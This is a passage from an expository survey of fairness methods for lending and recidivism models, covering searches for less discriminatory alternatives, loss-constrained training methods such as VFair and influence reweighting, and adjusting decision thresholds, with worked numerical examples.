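The bound holds throughout the search with probability $1-\alpha$, so a company can look at its results after every model and still rely on the bound. With $\alpha=0.05$, the chance that the next model improves on the best gap so far is at most 7.4% after 100 models and 1% after 1,000. If that gap is 10 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 10 points, so the expected improvement is at most 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. The company stops when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost of training another model.

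The rule is cautious because it assumes the next improvement could remove the whole gap. In most of the experiments, following it meant training tens of unnecessary models. The actual gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and sooner in several cases. Computing costs were negligible, at about $0.00004 per model, though they would be higher with more data.

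### Changing features and types of model

If retraining doesn't help much, the engineer can make larger changes to the model. Black and colleagues suggest trying different sets of features, ways of filling in missing data, and hyperparameters (settings such as the depth of a decision tree). Developers already try many such combinations to improve accuracy, so recording the selection-rate gap of each one adds little work. Black and colleagues also point out that Upstart's monitor found its disputed alternative model without exploring every stage of development.

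The choice between types of model can matter more than the choice of seed. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well five types predicted which American mortgage applications from 2021 lenders had denied. Random forests were the most accurate, at a little over 67%, but their false positive rates for Black and White applicants differed by 43 points. K-nearest neighbours, which classifies each application by looking at the most similar ones, was also relatively accurate, and its false positive rates differed by only 4 points.

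However, the ranking depends on the measure. When Samad and colleagues checked how often each model's predicted denials were correct, the two groups differed by 3 points under the random forest and 19 under k-nearest neighbours. Their accuracy figures measure agreement with lenders' past decisions, because the data don't record who repaid. The comparison therefore shows that model types can differ greatly in fairness, but it doesn't show which type a lender should use.

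Few outsiders know how thoroughly companies search for less discriminatory models. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending in the United States, found that companies' search methods vary widely.

### Optimising fairness within a loss limit

Random retraining finds a fairer model only by chance. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that picking at random among all sufficiently accurate sets of decisions gives a much less fair result than searching for the fairest one.

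They also proved that, with enough data, the average set of decisions within a small error tolerance makes about as many mistakes as the tolerance allows, because there are many more ways to make many mistakes than to make few. With 1,000 people and a limit of 200 mistakes, more than 99% of the permitted sets of decisions contain at least 197 mistakes. Trained models aren't random picks from this collection, because training favours accuracy, which is why the random forests in the Adult experiment could gain utility. Still, a company that searches hard for fairness should treat its tolerance as a loss it may incur.

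Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, search for the fairest model directly. With $\tilde f$ as the current model and $\delta$ as the tolerance, they solve

$$\min_{f}\ |\text{disparity}(f)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}(f)\le(1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\tilde f).$$

If the current model's loss is 0.200 and the tolerance is 1%, the new model's loss can be at most 0.202. Many fairness methods instead limit disparity and minimise loss. Coston and colleagues argue that a lender may find it easier to specify an acceptable default rate than an acceptable gap between two groups' risk scores. Their method also needs only the current model's average loss, so an auditor can use it without seeing the model's individual predictions.

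The algorithm looks for the model with the lowest sum of disparity and loss, where loss is multiplied by a weight. It then raises the weight if that model's loss exceeds the limit and lowers it if the loss is below the limit. After many rounds, it combines the models it has found. The result can be a mixture of two models, one of which is chosen at random to score each applicant.

Coston and colleagues used the method to audit the COMPAS risk assessment tool on records from Broward County. They searched for the smallest and largest disparities among logistic regression models that used only age and number of prior offences and whose loss was within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows the average risk score of Black defendants minus that of White defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

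| | Smallest | Largest | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Defendants who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Defendants who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger disparity than any of these simple models on all three measures. But none of the simple models eliminated the disparity among people who did not reoffend, so eliminating it may require accepting a higher loss or using better features. The data omitted defendants who stayed in jail.

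Lenders have a similar gap in their data because they don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Coston and colleagues used 7,414 personal loan applications from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of which were funded. They estimated the chance of default from the funded applications and used the estimates to fill in the missing outcomes. The search then reduced the difference in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and others, with little change in AUC. Testing the models only on funded applicants would have understated this difference.

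The researchers had to simulate which applications received funding and which applicants defaulted so that they would know the right answers. In the simulation, funding depended only on the recorded features, as the method assumes. Real loan officers, like the judges in the bail study, may also act on unrecorded information.

### Checking every linear model with an integer programme

A company that finds no fairer model may want proof that none exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) offers a method for proving this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. The method searches for the least discriminatory classifier whose false positive and false negative rates stay within limits set by the lender's business needs. It either returns a fairer model or proves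 that no linear classifier within those limits has a smaller disparity.

It does this with an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each applicant has an unknown that equals 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so the computer can count approvals and mistakes exactly. The computer divides the possible models into batches and calculates the best result that any model in a batch could achieve. If that result is worse than one it has already found, it can discard the whole batch without checking each model. The proof applies only to linear models and to the data at hand, so a different type of model might still be fairer.

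Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, applied integer programming to RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Their models were simple scoring systems with whole-number weights. They had records of 17,542 releases and tested the models on people released in 2019. With a tolerance of one percentage point of training error, the search reduced the largest gap in error rates between any two groups to 5 points on the test data.

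The existing tool had gaps of up to 15 points on the same people and missed 84% of those who reoffended. But most of the improvement over it came from better models and data. Scoring systems trained without a fairness objective already had average gaps of 2.5 points in false positive rates and 5.9 in false negative rates on the test data. Their gap in false positive rates was 30 points on the training data, so the training gap poorly predicted the gap for later releases.

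Each search ran for two hours without proving that it had found the fairest scoring system. For a problem of this size, integer programming may be a good way to find fairer models but not to prove that a model is the fairest possible.

### Why the fairest model can be hard to find

Laufer and colleagues proved that finding a less discriminatory model is NP-hard, even for a company that knows everything about the population except which individuals will repay. This means no known algorithm solves every case without its running time growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Faster computers may therefore not solve this problem.

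Suppose applicants fall into types, and everyone of the same type has identical features. The company has to approve or refuse each type as a whole. Approving a type adds a fixed amount to utility and a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the selection-rate gap. The company needs to approve a set of types that together provide enough utility and whose effects on the gap nearly cancel out.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a problem of this kind. The puzzle is to find out whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero. Take the list 5, 3, −8, 4. The company can turn it into a population by doubling each number and using group A for positive numbers and group B for negative ones:

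- 10 people of type 1 in group A
- 6 people of type 2 in group A
- 16 people of type 3 in group B
- 8 people of type 4 in group A

All of these people would repay. The population also includes one more person in group A who would repay, and enough defaulters to make the groups equal in size. The defaulters are all of one type, and there are so many of them that approving that type is never worthwhile.

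The company currently approves only the one extra person, so its gap is one person. Every other useful type adds an even number of people to one group. A smaller gap therefore requires approving equal numbers from both groups, which is possible only if some numbers in the list add up to zero. Here 5, 3 and −8 add up to zero, so the company can approve types 1, 2 and 3, with 16 people from each group. The answer is easy to see with four numbers, but 50 numbers have more than a quadrillion possible combinations.

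The problem becomes manageable if the company accepts a small remaining gap. It can round each type's effect on the gap to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point and consider the types one at a time. Many combinations then have the same rounded gap, and for each rounded gap the company needs to keep only the combination with the highest utility. There are about 20,000 possible rounded gaps between −100 and 100 points, compared with a quadrillion combinations. With 50 types, the resulting gap is within half a point of the smallest possible.

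Laufer and colleagues conclude that computational difficulty is a weak excuse for a company with a large avoidable disparity. The hard cases offer only a tiny possible improvement, like the gap of one person above, and a law could reasonably ignore them. Their approximation result assumes that the company knows each type's true chance of repaying. A real company has to estimate those chances from limited data, which may be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

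### People whose outcome depends on which model is chosen

Choosing a fairer model also changes who receives a loan or goes free. In the example with ten applicants, one woman who would repay is refused only because the lender chose Model 2. Her refusal helps no one in particular, since the lender approves another woman, who will default, instead.

Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens. They collected 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates, and applied them to the people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people on average. All 78 systems gave the same prediction for about 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, the prediction depended on the choice of system. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

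The scoring systems disagreed much less than they would have if they had made mistakes independently, because they tended to be wrong about the same people. If two models each have an error rate of $e$ and make mistakes independently, they disagree about a share $2e(1-e)$ of people. The systems without a fairness objective had an error rate of about 35% on the test data, so with independent mistakes they would have agreed about only 54.5% of people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as never letting progress in rehabilitation raise a person's risk score, may have made the systems more alike.

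One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 systems assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. The table compares this rule with the average scoring system trained without a fairness objective.

| On people released in 2019 | Average scoring system | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% |
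| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% |

The rule wrongly labels fewer people as likely to reoffend, but misses nearly twice as many of those who do. It is more accurate partly because 71% of people in the test data did not reoffend, so a more lenient rule is right more often. A single model with a higher cut-off might have had much the same effect. The equivalent rule in lending would approve anyone whom at least one good model approves, which would probably lead to more defaults.

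Instability can also affect one group more than others. Dai and colleagues show that a person's chance of getting a different decision depends largely on how certain the prediction is. If members of one group are more often close to the cut-off, perhaps because the lender has less information about them, more of their outcomes will depend on an arbitrary choice between models, even if the chosen model selects every group at the same rate.

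## Training a model with utility as a hard constraint

An engineer who trains many models and keeps the fairest can choose only among models that ordinary training happens to produce. The engineer can instead add fairness to the training objective, so that training optimizes for it directly. The drop in utility then depends on how the objective combines fairness with loss.

### Three objectives

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weight a lender's model gives to income. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss, $D(\theta)$ the disparity between groups, and $\theta^*$ the parameters of the unconstrained model. The engineer can choose among three objectives:

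- **Fairness limit:** minimise $L(\theta)$ while $D(\theta)\le c$.
- **Weighted sum:** minimise $L(\theta)+\lambda D(\theta)$.
- **Loss limit:** minimise $D(\theta)$ while $L(\theta)\le(1+\gamma)L(\theta^*)$.

Limiting the fairness gap during training keeps the gap small, however much the loss rises. Coston and colleagues instead limited the loss in their search for fairer models, which protects utility but doesn't limit the gap that remains. Training on a weighted sum of the loss and the gap sets no limit on either in advance.

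Suppose a lender can build only three models, and measures loss by the error rate.

| | Error rate | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 13% | 12 points |
| Model 3 | 14% | 0 points |

If the lender can tolerate an error rate of 13%, a loss limit selects Model 2. A weighted sum never does. With $\lambda$ below 0.2 it selects Model 1, and with $\lambda$ above 0.2 it selects Model 3, so a tiny change in the weight moves the error rate by four points. (A lender willing to randomise could do better than Model 2 by using Model 3 for three quarters of applicants and Model 1 for the rest. The average error rate would be 13% and the gap 5 points.)

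Weighted sums skip models in this way when the frontier has a dent. If the frontier is convex, meaning it has no dents, every point on it is the best choice for some weight. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) links the solutions of the weighted and constrained forms for one regression problem, but warns that convexity is not guaranteed in general for problems with several objectives.

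Even on a convex frontier, the right weight is hard to guess, because loss and disparity have different units. Engineers usually train models at many weights and plot the results as a curve. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets the people affected by a system negotiate the weights. It expresses eight kinds of fairness as ratios, where 1 means parity, and assigns a weight to accuracy and to each ratio. Some ratios compare whole groups, and others compare pairs of similarly qualified people from different groups. On four datasets, changing the weights shifted the balance among the kinds of fairness as well as between fairness and accuracy. Negotiating the weights is a sensible way to bring disagreements into the open, but nobody can tell from a weight alone how much accuracy will be lost.

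### Minimising disparity within a loss limit

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) gave an early version of the loss limit for classifiers such as logistic regression. The method first replaces the selection-rate gap with something easier to minimise, because the gap itself gives no indication of which way to adjust the model. A small change in the parameters usually changes nobody's decision, so the gap stays constant and then jumps.

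Their substitute is the covariance between group membership and the score. Let $z_i$ be 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, let $\bar z$ be its average, and let $d_\theta(x_i)$ be how far person $i$'s score lies above the cut-off (negative if below). The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)\right|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le(1+\gamma)\,L(\theta^*).$$

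The quantity between the bars is the difference between the two groups' average scores, multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. It changes smoothly with the parameters. For linear models, the optimization problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates, however. Suppose four people in group A score 1, 1, 1 and −3 relative to the cut-off, and four in group B score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, but the lender approves three people from group A and one from group B. In the data Zafar and colleagues used, lower covariance went with more equal selection rates, but they had no proof that it always would. An engineer who uses this method should therefore check the selection rates directly.

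Zafar and colleagues write that setting $\gamma=0$ gives the greatest fairness possible with no loss in accuracy. For logistic regression, this setting usually doesn't improve fairness, because the loss normally has a single lowest point and only the unconstrained model reaches it. Setting $\gamma=0$ can improve fairness only when many different models reach the same lowest loss, as can happen with large neural networks.

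A small tolerance can achieve much more, because loss is nearly flat around its lowest point and rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. Suppose removing the covariance completely would raise the loss by 4%. Limiting the increase to 1% then lets the engineer remove about half of the covariance, and limiting it to 0.04% about a tenth. The first reductions add little loss for the same reason as when a lender moves its thresholds.

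A limit on average loss does not protect individuals. Zafar and colleagues noticed this when they used records of 41,188 bank clients to predict who would open a term deposit. They compared clients aged 25 to 60 with all other clients, who had the higher selection rate. Classifiers trained under a fairness limit reached parity only by reclassifying people in the second group as non-customers, which lost the least accuracy but is not what a bank looking for customers would want.

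They therefore also tried a separate limit for each person:

$$L_i(\theta)\le(1+\gamma_i)\,L_i(\theta^*).$$

In the experiments, the new classifiers had to keep every positive prediction the original classifier gave to people in the group with the higher selection rate. They narrowed the gap between the groups by giving positive predictions to more people in both. At the same level of fairness, they were less accurate than classifiers with only an overall limit.

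### VFair's substitute for group labels

Zafar and colleagues' method needs group labels for training, though not for making decisions. Many organisations don't have these labels. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VFair, a method that limits loss without using group labels. "Rawlsian" refers to the philosopher John Rawls, and here it means that groups should have similar utility.

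The idea is that if a model had exactly the same loss on every person, it would have the same average loss in every group, however anyone drew the groups. VFair therefore reduces the spread of individual losses. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on person $i$, $\mu$ as the mean loss and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the losses, it aims to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \sigma(\theta)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\mu)^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\theta)\le\delta.$$

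The limit on mean loss is essential because a useless model can have zero spread. For example, a model that predicts a 50% chance of repayment for every applicant has the same loss on all of them.

Wang and colleagues prove that the largest difference in average loss between any two groups is at most a constant times $\sigma$. They acknowledge that the bound is not very tight, but this understates how loose it is. The constant grows roughly with the square of the number of people and is about 700,000 for 1,000 people.

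Basic statistics gives a much better bound for two groups. The variance of all the losses is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them. If group A makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the variance between the groups is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the squared difference in their average losses. This part can't exceed the total, so

$$|\text{loss}_A-\text{loss}_B|\ \le\ \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}.$$

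For two groups of equal size, the difference is at most $2\sigma$. If one group makes up only 1% of the population, the limit is about $10\sigma$. Reducing the spread therefore protects large groups much better than small ones, although small groups may need protection most.

### One training step in VFair

Training changes the parameters in many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. VFair has two gradients, $\nabla\mu$ for the mean loss and $\nabla\sigma$ for its spread, and combines them as

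$$\lambda\nabla\mu+\nabla\sigma,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(1-\frac{\nabla\mu\cdot\nabla\sigma}{\|\nabla\mu\|^2},\ \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

This looks like a weighted sum, except that VFair recalculates the weight at every step. The first expression in the brackets makes the weight large enough that the step lowers mean loss at least as much as an ordinary training step would.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $\nabla\mu=(1,0)$ and $\nabla\sigma=(-2,1)$. The two goals conflict over the first parameter, since lowering it reduces the mean loss but increases the spread. The product $\nabla\mu\cdot\nabla\sigma$ is $1\times(-2)+0\times1=-2$, so the first expression equals $1+2=3$. If the mean loss is 0.4 and the spread 0.2, the second expression equals 2. The weight is therefore 3, and the combined gradient is

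$$3\times(1,0)+(-2,1)=(1,1).$$

With a step size of 0.01, both parameters fall by 0.01. The table compares this step with two alternatives. The figures are approximate because they treat the gradients as constant over the step.

| | Combined gradient | Change in mean loss | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (1, 0) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Weight fixed at 1 | (−1, 1) | +0.01 | −0.03 |
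| VFair | (1, 1) | −0.01 | +0.01 |

VFair lowers mean loss by as much as ordinary training does. In this step the spread still increases, but by half as much as under ordinary training. With a weight fixed at 1, the spread would fall, but mean loss would rise.

The second expression, $\mu/\sigma$, prevents a different problem. A VFair step is equivalent to an ordinary step in which person $i$ has the weight

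$$\lambda+\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

In the example, someone with the average loss, 0.4, has a weight of 3, someone with a loss of 0.8 has a weight of 5, and someone with no loss has a weight of 1. If $\lambda$ were below $\mu/\sigma$, which is 2 here, the weight of people with no loss would be negative, and training would tend to make their predictions worse.

### VFair's results

Wang and colleagues compared VFair with unconstrained models on several datasets, four of which are in the table below. They grouped people by sex and race in COMPAS and Law School (a dataset on law students and the bar exam), by four attributes in Communities and Crime, and by sex in AgeDB, where the model estimates people's ages from photographs. All four tasks were treated as regression, with squared error as the loss. In each cell, the first figure is for the unconstrained model and the second is for VFair.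 All figures are averages over ten runs on test data, multiplied by 100. Subtracting the gap from the worst-served group's error gives the best-served group's error.

| | Overall error | Worst-served group | Best-served group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 23.08 / 23.15 | 24.49 / 23.83 | 21.99 / 22.90 | 2.50 / 0.93 |
| Law School | 12.88 / 12.95 | 19.75 / 19.08 | 12.42 / 12.45 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
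| Communities and Crime | 41.15 / 41.17 | 109.72 / 106.40 | 3.16 / 1.86 | 106.56 / 104.54 |
| AgeDB | 4.25 / 3.57 | 4.32 / 3.63 | 4.17 / 3.51 | 0.15 / 0.12 |

On COMPAS, the largest gap in error between groups fell by almost two thirds, with no significant change in overall error. But more than half of that reduction came from higher error in the best-served group, so the result fails the per-group no-harm condition. On Law School, the gap narrowed almost entirely because error fell in the worst-served group.

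The COMPAS result is also less impressive because the unconstrained model predicted poorly. A model that predicts 0.5 for every defendant has an error of 25 and no gap, and the unconstrained model's error was only about 2 points lower. Moving its predictions towards 0.5 therefore narrowed the gap without adding much error. The same change would add more error to a more accurate model.

VFair helped much less when the researchers treated the tasks as classification and measured accuracy. The largest accuracy gap fell from 7.15 to 6.25 percentage points on COMPAS and from 16.13 to 15.71 on Adult. Neither change was statistically significant.

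This is because accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off a prediction falls. Suppose a lender's model gives each of two applicants a 90% chance of repaying, but only one will repay. Under the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, their losses are 0.11 for the repayer and 2.30 for the defaulter. If training lowers the predictions to 70% for the repayer and 60% for the defaulter, the losses become 0.36 and 0.92. This brings the losses much closer together, but the lender still approves both applicants and is still wrong about the defaulter.

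CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, was an exception. Wang and colleagues measured performance on it by the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. The worst-served group's score rose from 70.2 to 75.7, and the overall score also rose slightly. They attribute this to the larger neural network used for images, which has more good solutions available. This fits with the difficulty of improving logistic regression with a tolerance of zero.

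They also tested what happens if the weight stays at 1 throughout training. The table shows accuracy on the classification tasks.

| | Unconstrained | Weight fixed at 1 | VFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Law School | 85.6% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| COMPAS | 66.7% | 55.2% | 66.8% |

The same weight was harmless on one dataset and lowered accuracy by more than 11 points on another, so an engineer who wants to use a fixed weight would have to find a suitable one for each dataset.

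VFair's rule protects only the loss on the training data, and only approximately, because it assumes very small steps and gradients calculated from all the data, while real training takes larger steps based on small batches. When the researchers used only the first expression for the weight, the one meant to protect mean loss, accuracy on the Law School dataset averaged 45%, because some runs ended with nearly the same prediction for everyone. They also selected, from each method's training run, the version whose loss was closest to that of a trained unconstrained model, which probably helped keep utility stable in their results. Neither the rule nor this selection guarantees low loss on new people. VFair also takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary model.

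### Reweighting training cases by their influence

An engineer can also keep the training objective and change how much each training case counts. Older reweighing methods give the same weight to everyone with the same group and label. *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) calculates a separate weight for each person and requires that the loss on a validation set does not rise.

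They need to know how the model would change without a given training case, but retraining it once for each case would take too long. They use an estimate from statistics called an influence function. For a quantity $f$, such as the disparity or the loss on the validation set, the estimated effect of removing case $i$ is

$$I_f(i)=\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ contains the current parameters. The gradient on the right measures how strongly case $i$ pulls on the parameters. $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts the pull into a distance that the parameters would move if the case were gone. The gradient on the left converts this movement into a change in $f$.

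Let $w_i$ be the fraction of case $i$'s weight that the engineer removes. The method chooses these fractions by solving

$$\min_w\sum_i w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_iI_{\text{fair}}(i)=-D,\quad\sum_i w_iI_{\text{util}}(i)\le0,\quad 0\le w_i\le1.$$

The first condition removes the estimated disparity $D$, and the second keeps the estimated loss from rising. Minimising the total leaves as much of the data intact as possible.

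Suppose the disparity is 5 units and only two cases can help. Removing the first would lower the disparity by 4 and raise the loss by 1. Removing the second would lower both by 2. The solution is to remove the first case and halve the weight of the second. This lowers the disparity by $4+1=5$, and the effects on the loss, $+1$ and $-1$, cancel out. The engineer then retrains the model with the new weights.

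Li and Liu prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some reweighting reduces the estimated disparity without raising the estimated loss. One condition is that the gradients of disparity and validation loss must not lie along the same line, so the model must still have room to improve on the validation set. This is nearly always true, because training minimised the loss on different people. But some of that room may come from chance in who ended up in the validation set, and an improvement that exploits it won't carry over to new people. The theorem also doesn't show how large the gain will be.

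The estimates have errors too. Li and Liu checked them by removing cases and retraining, and found them accurate for single cases but less so for 250 at once. The method also minimises a smooth substitute for the disparity, as Zafar and colleagues' method does. Li and Liu compensate by loosening or tightening the two conditions according to the results on the validation set.

On the Adult and COMPAS data, most of their models became fairer at the same or slightly higher test accuracy, while most of the other methods they tried lost accuracy. In a few cases, their method lost a little accuracy but greatly improved fairness. The gains were clearest for equal opportunity. For demographic parity, they acknowledge that reweighting can't avoid the conflict caused by different base rates.

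*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further. The first version of the method finds the training cases that help one group and harm the other, and gives them all the same reduced weight. It chooses the weight that minimises a combined measure of unfairness while keeping utility above $(1-\tau)$ times its original level, where $\tau$ is a tolerance set by the engineer. The second version gives each case its own weight.

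Yang and colleagues tested both versions on seven datasets with four measures: the gaps in selection rates, false positive rates and error rates, and a measure of equalized odds. The disparity fell by more than half in 17 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure with the shared weight, and in 19 with the more flexible individual weights.

### Helping the worst-served group without waste

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) instead considers only models that are Pareto-efficient across groups, meaning that no other model is at least as good for every group and better for one. Among these, it chooses the model whose worst-served group has the lowest loss. Overall accuracy may fall by any amount, as long as making some groups worse off allows gains for others.

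To find this model, they minimise a weighted average of the groups' losses,

$$\sum_g m_g\,E[\ell\mid G=g],$$

where the weights $m_g$ are positive and add up to 1. After each round of training, the algorithm increases the weights of groups whose loss is no better than the best worst-group loss so far, and trains again. For convex problems, Martinez and colleagues prove that every efficient model minimises this average for some set of weights.

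They used the method to predict which intensive care patients would die, based on clinical notes. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Including the outcome makes this an unusual kind of group fairness. Among patients who died, for example, accuracy is the share whose death the model predicted.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst-served group |
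|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Equal numbers sampled from each group | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax Pareto model | 76.2% | 72.6% |

The worst-served group gained almost 54 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by 13 points. Most of the gain came from counting the groups equally, which is much simpler than the full method. A hospital that insists on keeping overall accuracy would have to reject both alternatives, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of utility here if missing a likely death is worse than a false alarm.

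On the Adult data, the same method changed very little. With logistic regression, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.0% for men, the group with lower accuracy, and fell from 92.3% to 91.9% for women. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated tests.

Martinez and colleagues describe their models as doing "no unnecessary harm". This is weaker than the per-group no-harm condition, because efficiency rules out only harm that benefits nobody. An efficient model can still be worse for some group than the model it replaces, as it was for women in the Adult data.

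They also show why it makes sense to start with the minimax model even if a law requires equal losses. Suppose some model has a loss of 0.2 in every group. The minimax model's worst-served group has a loss of at most 0.2, so every other group does too. To comply with the law, the engineer can worsen the other groups' predictions until their losses match the worst-served group's, and no group's loss will exceed 0.2.

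*Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) uses a related fact to search for such models differently. If the groups' weighted losses are equal and no other model lowers all of them at once, then no model has a lower maximum weighted loss. The search can therefore look for a model that meets both conditions instead of directly minimising the loss of the worst-served group, which is awkward because the worst-served group can change at any step.

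### Separate classifiers that each group would prefer

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, train a separate, or decoupled, classifier for each group and protect the accuracy of every group. Let $h_0$ be a single classifier trained on everyone without group labels, $h_g$ the classifier for group $g$, and $R_g$ the error rate in that group. For every pair of groups $g$ and $g'$, they require

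$$R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_{g'}).$$

The first condition is rationality, which here means the per-group no-harm condition with the pooled classifier as the baseline. The second is envy-freeness. If both hold, then judging by their group's average, people who want accurate predictions have no reason to hide or misreport their group.

The approach helps most when the same features mean different things in different groups, as with the borrowers who often change address. In an example from Ustun and colleagues, the pooled classifier fits the slightly larger group and is wrong about 33% of that group and 67% of the other. Requiring a single classifier to be equally accurate for both groups gives each an error rate of 50%, while using separate classifiers gives each an error rate of 33%.

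Adding group membership as a feature is not always enough. It lets a linear model add or subtract a fixed number of points for each group, but the model still can't treat frequent changes of address as a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other.

The danger is that a small group's classifier has too little data to learn from. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, had proposed helping small groups with transfer learning, which uses data from the other groups as well. Ustun and colleagues point out that in Dwork and colleagues' own experiments, separate classifiers could still do harm. They therefore calculated how many people a group needs for its classifier to be safe. With $K$ groups and $M$ possible classifiers, both conditions hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every group has at least

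$$n_g\ge\frac{64\ln M+4\ln(2K^2/\delta)}{\varepsilon_g^2}$$

training cases. Here $\varepsilon_g$ is the smallest margin, in training error, by which the group's own classifier beats the alternatives. With 1,000 possible classifiers, four groups, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, each group needs about 47,000 people. The formula is cautious, and fewer people may be enough in practice, but it shows why a good result on the training data is weak evidence for a small group.

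Ustun and colleagues' procedure therefore decides which groups should have their own classifiers. It starts with the pooled classifier, then tries dividing people by one attribute, such as sex, and training a classifier for each group. It keeps dividing, each time choosing the split that seems least likely to violate the two conditions. It then uses a statistical test on held-out data to compare the classifiers, and discards sets that fail. A hospital might end up with one classifier for all women and separate ones for younger and older men. On real datasets, the procedure improved accuracy without violating the conditions on test data.

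The accuracy gap between groups can grow even when accuracy improves for every group. If separate classifiers raise accuracy by ten points in the best-served group and by one point in the worst-served group, both conditions hold but the gap grows by nine points. The hospital also needs to know each patient's group whenever it makes a prediction.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* needs no group labels for its specialised classifiers, because it learns its own groups. It trains these classifiers together with another that assigns people to groups. The assigning classifier gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, rather than a single group, so training can improve the assignments in small steps. In the paper's experiments, the method outperformed some methods that had access to group labels.

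The method's guarantee covers the learned groups, which may not match race or sex, so a demographic group spread across several learned groups could still lose accuracy. The training objective also rewards each classifier for making mistakes about people assigned to other classifiers. This encourages specialisation, but it also makes envy-freeness easier to satisfy, because people have no reason to prefer another group's classifier if it would be wrong about them.

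## Changing decision thresholds after training

An organisation that can't retrain its model can still change the cut-offs that turn scores into decisions. A lower cut-off for one group raises that group's true positive rate, and a higher one for everyone else keeps the total number of people selected the same. This is the main form of post-processing, which means adjusting a model's outputs after training. It requires only scores, group membership and some past outcomes, so it also works on a model bought from a vendor.

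### Moving ten places out of a hundred

Suppose a programme has 100 places for two groups, each with 100 people in need. It first selects everyone whose predicted chance of need is above 40%. To equalise the true positive rates, it then moves ten places from people in group A with a 42% chance of need to people in group B with a 38% chance.

| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Places, A / B | 57 / 43 | 47 / 53 |
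| Expected people in need selected, A / B | 34.2 / 26.2 | 30 / 30 |
| True positive rate, A / B | 34% / 26% | 30% / 30% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 60.0% |

Those ten places used to reach 4.2 people in need on average and now reach 3.8, so the programme loses 0.4 expected correct selections. The loss is small because people just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same chance of need. If the next ten people in group B each had only a 20% chance of need, the loss would be 2.2, and the true positive rates would still differ.

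Because the number of places is fixed, giving more places to group B leaves fewer for group A. The programme reaches about four fewer people in need in group A, which the precision figure doesn't show.

### Setting the cut-offs in practice

Rodolfa and colleagues find the cut-offs by ranking people in a validation set. They sort each group by score and record, for each person, the share of the group's people in need who rank at or above that person. They then merge the groups into one list, ordered by that share, and take the first $k$ people, where $k$ is the number of places. Each group gets as many places as it has people among those $k$. When new people arrive, the programme fills each group's places with that group's highest scorers.

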